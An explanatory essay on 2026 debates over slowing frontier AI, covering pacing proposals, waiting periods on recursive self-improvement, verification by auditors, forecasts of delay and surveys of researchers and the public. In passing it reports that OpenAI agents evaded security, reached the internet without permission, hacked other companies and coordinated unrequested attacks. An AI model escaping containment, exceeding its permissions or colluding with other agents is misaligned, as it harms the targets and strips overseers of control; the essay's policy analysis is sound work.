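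Accelerationists think leaving the industry unregulated is the right choice, not a sign that the government is failing. Critics have to show that the danger is greater than the president believes. Complaining that politics is slow doesn't help, because more experts and quicker procedures would also let this administration remove rules faster. The remedies for an unwilling government are elections, public pressure, lawsuits and action by the states.

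Europe's late standards are a better example of slowness. The remedies there are practical, such as hiring more engineers and starting technical work before the law passes, and an election would not have finished the standards sooner.

Congress's third problem is deadlock. It can act quickly when it agrees, but it has passed neither a law on frontier safety nor one to override state laws, because each side can block what the other wants. A bargain that might break the deadlock would give companies a single national rule in place of many, but with real penalties.

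Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they will not have enough votes to override a presidential veto. Until January 2029, a binding federal law on frontier AI will need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses.

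## What lies between full speed and a halt?

Most practical proposals fall between full speed and a halt, since few people who want AI slowed want it stopped for good, and few accelerationists object to every precaution. The proposals differ in what they would slow, which could be a model's release to customers, its training, or its use inside the company to build its successor. They also differ in who would enforce the limit. With a binding American law unlikely while Trump is president, several of the newest proposals begin with promises by the companies.

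| Proposal | What it would slow | Who would enforce it | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences first (2002 and 2023) | Dangerous technologies, relative to protective ones | Mostly nobody, since funders choose what to build | Building protection |
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Companies, or governments if they refused | Writing shared safety rules |
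| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Governments, presumably | Scientific agreement and public consent |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Nothing yet | An international system that doesn't exist yet | Addressing new risks, if the need arises |
| Amodei's proposed law (November 2026) | Use of new models in AI research, and unsafe models | A government agency | Testing and alignment |
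| OpenAI's shared limits (November 2026) | Models beyond an agreed score | Companies checking one another | Learning to understand and monitor models |
| Cap on research computing (November 2026) | Research that makes AI more capable | Independent auditors | Negotiating something more durable |

### Building the defences first

In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed that societies should try to change the order in which technologies arrive by delaying dangerous ones and speeding up ones that protect people. He called this differential technological development. The philosopher Toby Ord endorsed the idea in 2020, arguing that speeding up protective technologies may be feasible even where preventing a risky one is not.

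Suppose that in five years anyone with some training will be able to make a deadly virus, and that a vaccine system fast enough to stop it will take seven years to build. People will be exposed for two years. If each year carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 10 per cent. Doubling the speed of all technology would shorten the exposed period to one year and halve the risk. Halving the speed would lengthen the period to four years and raise the risk to about 19 per cent.

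So accelerationists are right that slowing down can be dangerous. But society could do better than either option by finishing the vaccine system two years sooner, which would remove the exposed period. The example assumes that only technology protects people. If they also need time to train doctors or pass laws, slowing everything down looks better than it does in this example.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this idea into a reply to effective accelerationism in November 2023. He called it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin agrees with Verdon that technology has done enormous good and that concentrated power is a great danger. But he doesn't think markets alone will produce the right technologies in the right order, and he takes the risk from superintelligence seriously. He wants engineers to favour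 inventions that make defending easier than attacking and don't require anyone to be in charge.

A good example is cleaner indoor air. Filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in schools would protect children from both ordinary flu and an engineered plague, and air filters can't be used to start a plague. This approach appeals to people who doubt that politics can steer AI, because no official has to catch or forbid anything. But it still needs public money or charity. Cleaning the air in one building also protects people the tenants would have infected elsewhere, and because those people don't pay rent, landlords will buy too few filters on their own.

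Many other tools serve both attack and defence. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps a hospital repair its systems and a criminal break into them. Whether defenders benefit more depends on who gets the model first and how quickly defenders install repairs. Many hospitals run old software for years. Even safety research can speed up AI development. Researchers worked on training models from human feedback partly to make them do what people want, and OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

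Some defensive technologies, such as air filters, also wouldn't protect people from a superintelligence. Buterin accepted in January 2025 that defensive technology might not be ready in time, and suggested making developers, owners and users of AI liable for harm. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's computing power for AI by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The bodies could approve all the chips or none, so they couldn't use the system to favour one company. Buterin advocates decentralisation, so his proposal for this much central control shows how far fear of superintelligence can move someone from the rest of their politics.

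### From a pause to a ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, during which companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules. Independent experts would check that everyone followed them. If the companies wouldn't pause, the letter called on governments to make them.

No leading company paused, and no government intervened. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. The letter worked better as publicity. The statement on extinction risk followed in May and the Bletchley summit in November, although the success of ChatGPT would probably have alarmed politicians anyway.

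In October 2025 the institute tried again, this time without a set end date. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

This statement asks for less than the letter in one way, because companies could go on improving ordinary products, but its ban could last for ever. Hinton and Yann LeCun have disagreed about the danger for years while looking at the same evidence, so broad agreement may never come. Supporters can answer that nobody should build superintelligence until experts do agree. A harder problem is knowing when a company has broken the ban. Developers train each model to be somewhat better at programming and research than the last, and nobody can yet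 say in advance which of these steps would produce superintelligence.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", a petition by more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, appeared in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they don't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want to be able to slow down later, with somebody outside the industry checking that everyone does.

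The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Dean Ball, who helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan in 2025 and now works at OpenAI. Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), quotes a first-day count in which about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's, 1.9 per cent of Google's and hardly anyone from xAI.

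OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Employees who signed it were therefore not rebelling against management. The percentages of staff who signed are hard to interpret, because many employees who didn't sign may never have considered the question, and the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement's wording was much too mild. It opens with the claim that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers announcing that a bridge could greatly improve commuting while they disagree about whether it is likely to collapse. He also doubted that "security measures" could contain a machine that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement understates the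 danger, but thought stronger wording would have lost too many signatures.

Sceptics have the opposite complaint. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* finds three claims in the statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that the option to slow it down is a good response. Each needs its own evidence. Someone who doubts the first could still support preparing for it, much as people buy fire extinguishers without expecting a fire. But governments that had the tools to slow AI could also use them to control the industry, and might use them too readily.

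### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Amodei went further and asked for a slowdown to begin. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that OpenAI's escaped agents had worked together fanatically on attacks nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

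Amodei says he didn't support a pause in 2023 because it was never clear what people would have done with the time. Models then couldn't plan or deceive well enough to be worth studying for those dangers, so he compares the idea to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can now study models that do cheat and hack. He thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

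This is a good answer for alignment research but a less convincing one for institutions. Nobody needed a dangerous model in 2023 to start training inspectors, writing auditing standards or negotiating with China, and in late 2026 the companies were only beginning to hire auditors. But a six-month pause might have achieved little and made politicians less willing to try another.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in order:

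- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. They check how it trains models as well as the finished product, and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify it.

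Anthropic committed to the first step at once and has since begun working with evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It can't take the second step alone, because competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei therefore wants the government to help. The third step faces all the difficulties of a race between countries that don't trust each other.

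### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible law. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

Amodei's plan would require companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally. As in his June proposal, outsiders would test the models and the government could block dangerous ones. It could block training and internal use as well as release. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they have obeyed every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s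 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points.

The most original part is the speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let an agency extend the period substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction under control.

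A wait of this kind covers a danger that rules about release don't. Governments can keep a model from customers. In the summer of 2026, Nolan reports, the Trump administration suspended two new Anthropic models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. But a company that can't sell a model may still be able to use it to build the next one, which is the use that drives recursive self-improvement.

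Someone would have to check that companies waited. annawang (2026) describes how this could work in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. To start the waiting period for a version of a model, a company would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. Changing even one weight would change the code, so the company couldn't later swap in a different model. Until the period ended, the company could use that version only for safety testing.

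The proposal would cover a model only if it was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so companies could go on making small improvements. An auditor could allow one version out early in an emergency, for example to fight another AI that was already causing damage. The company could also continue training during the wait; annawang worries that banning this would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing and would let improvements build up into a sudden jump in capability.

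A hash proves which model the company submitted, but not that nobody is secretly using it. To check that, the auditor would need to see what the company's computers were running, so this proposal depends on the inside access that Amodei also wants.

### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the rule as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research that makes later ones more capable. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days he recommends for everyone as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic went public in November, and its share price briefly fell below the offering price. The price rose about 8 per cent on the morning of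 Amodei's announcement, so the new commitments don't seem to have frightened investors, though share prices move for many reasons.

The company also put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this, and Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is hard to judge without knowing how serious the problems were, but better security leaves foreign rivals less to steal during a slowdown.

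In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. Stopping after an accident is roughly what Jensen Huang says companies will do. Anthropic's later delay is more unusual because it was not a response to an accident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes both delays.

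### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on limits for the models themselves. He published his proposal on 22 November, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The textbook definition is

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p),

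where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If the model always gives the right answer a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1, and lower scores are better.

OpenAI published such scores for its own models for the first time, and they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Since these figures are below 1, they evidently use a different scale, perhaps the average in the formula without the exponential. As the scores have improved, models have become able to converse fluently, then to hack at an expert level, and most recently to solve open problems in mathematics.

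Companies would promise not to exceed a certain score until they understood their models well and could monitor them better. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should begin. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These limits would change over time.

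A single number is attractive because it is easy to measure and doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous skill will appear next. But every company would have to use the same text, and none of their models could have seen it in training. An outsider would have to run the test, because a company that wanted to stay under the limit could test a deliberately weakened version. A model can also gain dangerous abilities after it has learned to predict text, for example when developers train it to work for hours as an agent. Pachocki allows for this by asking for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", but agreeing on the other measurements may be much harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will discover how difficult such an agreement is.

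### How much time would these steps buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate the effect of Anthropic's steps using a computer model of recursive self-improvement. The forecasters add a restriction, run the model under many different assumptions, and measure how much later each milestone arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, finds that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

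Six weeks without the new model can set Anthropic back by only a few days, because its research continues in the meantime. If the model would have made that research 6 per cent faster, the researchers lose only about two and a half days of work by going without it for 42 days. The training that starts in January can also use whatever they have learned since November.

Waiting periods slow AI development more because they apply to every new AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence using the same forecasting model as Lifland, so their results aren't an independent check on Lifland's.

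| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automating nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

For the longer wait, Lifland made the generous assumption that the rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Even so, the delays are far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A longer wait would widen that gap. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier.

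Nobody has seen AI research become fully automatic, so the forecasters can't check their model against a past example. The exact number of days deserves little trust. The ranking is more believable, since a delay repeated with every AI model should achieve more than one that happens once.

Another way to gain time is to limit the computing power used for research that makes AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies move chips away from this research, regularly disclose what they use their chips for, and have independent auditors verify the disclosures. In one example, the research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the stage when AI rapidly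 improves itself, by a year. Companies might resist this less than a halt because they would have more computing power to sell.

The forecasters don't think a year would be enough. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, longer than the American lead over China could last. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Larsen and Dean would use the year to set up a more durable agreement.

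Olle Häggström, the mathematician who attacked Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence, is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. If people lose control after six more generations of models, and progress stops completely during every wait, they gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop the car, and he says Buterin also supports a unilateral stop.

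Häggström is right that 14 days can't solve a problem that takes years. Amodei doesn't claim that it can, and calls it "a first small step". Waiting may have some value as practice, which is why Lifland welcomes the experiment. A company that has never waited would find it hard to wait for 90 days in an emergency. Two weeks of testing could also catch faults before a model helped to design its successor. But annawang warns that some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or a model works on a task for a long time.

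A delay this short also needs to reduce risk only slightly to be worthwhile. Suppose Anthropic's training delay postpones AI's benefits by two and a half days, and that AI would otherwise prevent every death. About 430,000 people would die during those days. By the break-even calculation used earlier for a full year, the delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points. No one knows whether 18,000 security repairs would do that. Critics who call the step trivial also contradict those who think all delay is deadly.

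### Objections to pacing

Opponents of pacing include Huang, the investor Michael Burry and Ravi Kumar S, who runs the technology services company Cognizant and wrote *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026) for Time. Mark Zuckerberg argued against central direction of AI in 2025. Like Huang, Kumar and Zuckerberg have a commercial interest, since Kumar's company helps businesses adopt AI and Zuckerberg's builds it.

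Huang objects that companies can stop by themselves when something goes wrong. People inside the companies are less confident. Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Embedded evaluators could test Huang's claim by seeing whether companies notice problems and what they do next, and they would have little to report if he's right.

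In a July 2025 essay, Zuckerberg argued that superintelligence should be a personal tool that people use for their own goals, and criticised others in the industry for wanting to direct it centrally. A body that decides how fast AI may advance would be a central power. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz concedes that pacing gives some group of people a way to steer the future and that there are good reasons to worry about this, but he thinks the alternative is worse. Proposals differ greatly in how much power they give officials. A fixed waiting period for everyone leaves them less discretion than a licence they can grant to one company and refuse to another. Zuckerberg's wish to share AI widely is also compatible with a delay in building the most capable models, provided that people get access to them afterwards.

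Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, makes a milder version of Burry's point that a slowdown favours incumbents, arguing that the companies may be sincere but would also benefit from time to catch up with the consequences of their own rapid advances. But a waiting period on only the newest models would hurt the leader most, since its rivals could keep improving until they drew level. An agreed ceiling is more suspicious, because if no company could build anything better, all of them could spend less on research and keep charging customers for their existing models. That would be a cartel even if it also made the world safer, so the public has an interest in governments supervising any agreement.

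It is fair to judge the companies by how they respond when a legislature proposes binding rules. Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that asks for shared limits but lobbies against audits may want limits that nobody can check. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards governments haven't yet required.

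Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, made the most common objection when he said America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The objection is much weaker against a two-week wait than against a long halt, since the American lead is usually several months.

### Could pacing make AI arrive sooner?

An accelerationist might support pacing too. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a saying popular with soldiers: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". One reason to believe it is that a disaster can delay a technology much longer than caution would. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in an American gene therapy trial. Regulators halted trials, investors fled, and the United States didn't approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017.

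Suppose that developing AI at full speed carries a 30 per cent chance of an accident so frightening that governments ban further progress for ten years. The average delay is then three years. If pacing adds a one-year delay but lowers the chance of a ban to 10 per cent, the average delay is two years, one from pacing and one from the remaining risk of a ban. People who care only about getting AI's benefits early should then prefer pacing.

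The argument doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence, so it could persuade people who are unmoved by talk of extinction. An OpenAI employee who signed the July statement and writes as viemccoy told accelerationist followers that they were all on the side of eliminating death and disease, and promised to fight any attempt to make a pause permanent.

But the calculation assumes an accident bad enough to provoke a ban but mild enough to leave someone to impose it. It also assumes that governments would react harshly. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, Washington accepted voluntary promises and did not call for a ban, so an accelerationist could reasonably expect a weaker backlash than the one that followed Gelsinger's death. The pacing also has to end on time. If a one-year limit lasted three years and the chance of a ban were still 10 per cent, the average delay would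 be four years, and full speed would be quicker.

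## How many AI researchers are worried, and what pace do they want?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys see at least a small chance that AI will end in catastrophe, but in 2023 only about a third of them wanted it to develop more slowly. Someone can think a technology is dangerous and still want it soon, or want AI slowed without trusting any government to do it. Headlines about "worried" researchers often fail to distinguish these beliefs, although people who hold only one of them may disagree about the same bill.

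### How likely do they think extinction is?

The usual starting point is a survey by AI Impacts, the research group of Katja Grace, who also wrote the essay on slowing down AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) contacted people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. In October 2023 they wrote to about 18,500 working email addresses, offering $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15 per cent) responded.

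Nearly everyone estimated the chance that machines better than people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. Each person also got one of three questions that asked about this more directly, so the team could see how much the wording affected the answers.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who said 10% or more |
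|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| The same as the second question, but within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. In the third row, people who considered only extinction from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as those who considered extinction from AI by any cause. The first risk can't be higher, because it is part of the second. Naming a particular route to disaster probably makes it easier to imagine.

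About 68 per cent of these researchers thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of those optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

Worried people may be more likely to answer such a survey. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague to avoid this, and they found no sign of a large bias. But 85 per cent of the people they contacted didn't reply. If all of these people would have given an answer below 10 per cent, the 47 per cent in the table would fall to about 7 per cent of everyone contacted. That is very unlikely, but nobody can rule out a smaller bias in either direction.

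Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting. In the journal version of the paper, published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare their results with a 2022 study of 88 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, against 3 per cent for the AI experts in the same study. In related research, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk that differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. The survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but its figures are a poor guide to the size of that danger.

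### What worries them most?

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked a different question and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could see the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from people with recent AI papers in an online archive. About 7.6 per cent started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 replies, roughly 4 per cent of the number invited.

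Only 3.4 per cent of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment or control. More people mentioned malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) or jobs (7.1). Karanam sorted most of the answers by hand and, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, calls the result a corrective to media hype.

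The London team's survey corrects the impression that AI researchers think mainly about extinction. But it doesn't show how many think extinction is a real possibility, because each person named only their greatest worry. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may still answer "misinformation" because it is already happening. The category of malicious use could also include catastrophic risks, such as a terrorist with an engineered virus. Both teams have a view to defend. Grace's group specialises in existential risk and took money from Open Philanthropy, a funder that shares the concern, while the London team wants policymakers to concentrate on harms people already see.

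Severin Field's much smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), shows that the same people can look worried or relaxed depending on the question. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading conference, and 111 responded. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

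Field suspects that some sceptics don't know the arguments. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the cause could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Opinions hardly changed, but a survey this small could easily miss a modest effect.

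### Faster or slower?

Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred rate, October 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Among published researchers, 38 per cent wanted faster progress and 35 per cent wanted slower, so accelerationists can reasonably point out that they had slightly more support than advocates of a slowdown. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so those who chose "faster" must have had reasons other than the fear of falling behind a rival. Those who chose "slower" may still have opposed a slowdown by one country alone.

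The "current speed" meant the speed in 2023. On average, respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics by itself within 27 years, but models were solving such problems by 2026. Someone content with the pace in 2023 might find today's much too fast, even if they had changed their mind only about how quickly AI would improve.

The London team tested support for the strong form of accelerationism by asking whether people agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 29 per cent agreed and about 40 per cent disagreed. Those who disagreed don't necessarily want a slowdown, since someone who likes the present pace would also disagree.

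Of the London respondents, 51 per cent thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. They were more likely than the doubters to want AI developed as fast as possible, and also to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent). The doubters worried more about hype. Expecting very powerful AI therefore seems to be associated with both enthusiasm and fear, which may be why Verdon and Yudkowsky can both expect it and still want opposite things.

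Field asked when people should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists, and offered four answers: never; "eventually, but not soon"; soon but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". The people from industry were more divided, with 36 per cent preferring rapid development. Judging by Field's percentages, that was only five people out of about 14.

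The newest survey suggests much wider support for slowing down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may well have shifted since 2023, because OpenAI's agents have broken into other companies and the heads of several AI companies have asked for slower progress. But the 2023 question was about AI in general, and a person could want frontier models slowed and medical software sped up. The new result also combines people who would slow frontier AI with people who would stop it. The more than 1,200 company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked only for the means to slow down later, so their signatures don't show whether they want to slow down now.

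Measuring the shift properly would require asking a similar group the 2023 question again. AI Impacts has repeated a question about safety research in this way. The share of respondents who thought society should give it higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. Most of the rise came before ChatGPT, so the headlines that followed can't explain all of it.

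### Do they trust governments to regulate it?

The best evidence on trust comes from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Between August and October 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom it found among the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences.

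Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, against 17 per cent of the public. But similar shares of the two groups, 56 per cent of experts and about six in ten adults, told Pew they worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. So fewer experts combine great optimism with hostility to regulation, as Andreessen does, than their optimism alone would suggest.

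Most experts (53 per cent) and most of the public (62 per cent) also doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively. At least 9 per cent of the experts, and probably many more, must have worried about too little regulation while lacking confidence in the regulator. These views are compatible, just as people can think the police are incompetent and still want burglary to be illegal. But the combination makes the polls easy to misuse, because opponents of regulation can cite the distrust and supporters can cite the demand for more regulation.

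Pew asked these questions before Trump returned to office and removed the federal rules, so confidence may have changed since. Pew also didn't ask about pace, and someone who wants stricter rules on AI in hiring may not want to slow the training of new models.

Researchers have trusted some public bodies more than others. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a 2019 survey of 524 published researchers, who had high trust in international organisations. Those organisations have little power over AI, which is a problem for anyone who wants it slowed.

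### Are company researchers less worried?

The surveys show only small differences between AI researchers in industry and those in universities, although industry researchers might be expected to play down the dangers of the technology that earns them their living. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent in both groups. Karanam found that about 3 per cent of each group named existential risk as their greatest worry. Company researchers in the London survey were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI, but also slightly more likely to name jobs as their main concern.

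University and company experts differ more over how far to trust companies. In Pew's survey, 60 per cent of university experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Company researchers may know from experience that their colleagues are careful. They may also find it uncomfortable to distrust an employer that pays them well, and those who distrusted their employer most may already have left.

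None of these surveys separates the staff of frontier companies from people who use machine learning at a bank or a carmaker, so they don't show how many of the people training the most capable models are afraid of those models. A random, anonymous survey inside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could measure this, but the companies would have to allow it.

### What does the public want?

Public opinion is easier to measure than researchers' opinion, and the data are more recent. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed was about right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Among researchers surveyed in 2023, the share who wanted "much faster"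 progress was alone twice that 8 per cent. Because the two surveys were three years apart, they can't show how much researchers and the public differ now.

People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting it halted. In another September poll, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 48 per cent of the British public would rather avoid AI and 41 per cent are afraid of it. Those figures don't show what pace people want, since a person could avoid chatbots and have no opinion about how quickly companies should train new ones.

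Americans want the government to act on AI even though they doubt the people running it. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few thought one party would handle it better than the other. Slightly under half considered competing with China highly important, although that is Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down.

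## Why do researchers build a technology they expect to be misused?

At a Royal Society conference in London in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton told Nick Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless" about AI. Hinton was then at Google, working on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all of today's AI. He expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The journalist Raffi Khatchadourian, who was standing nearby, reported the exchange in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

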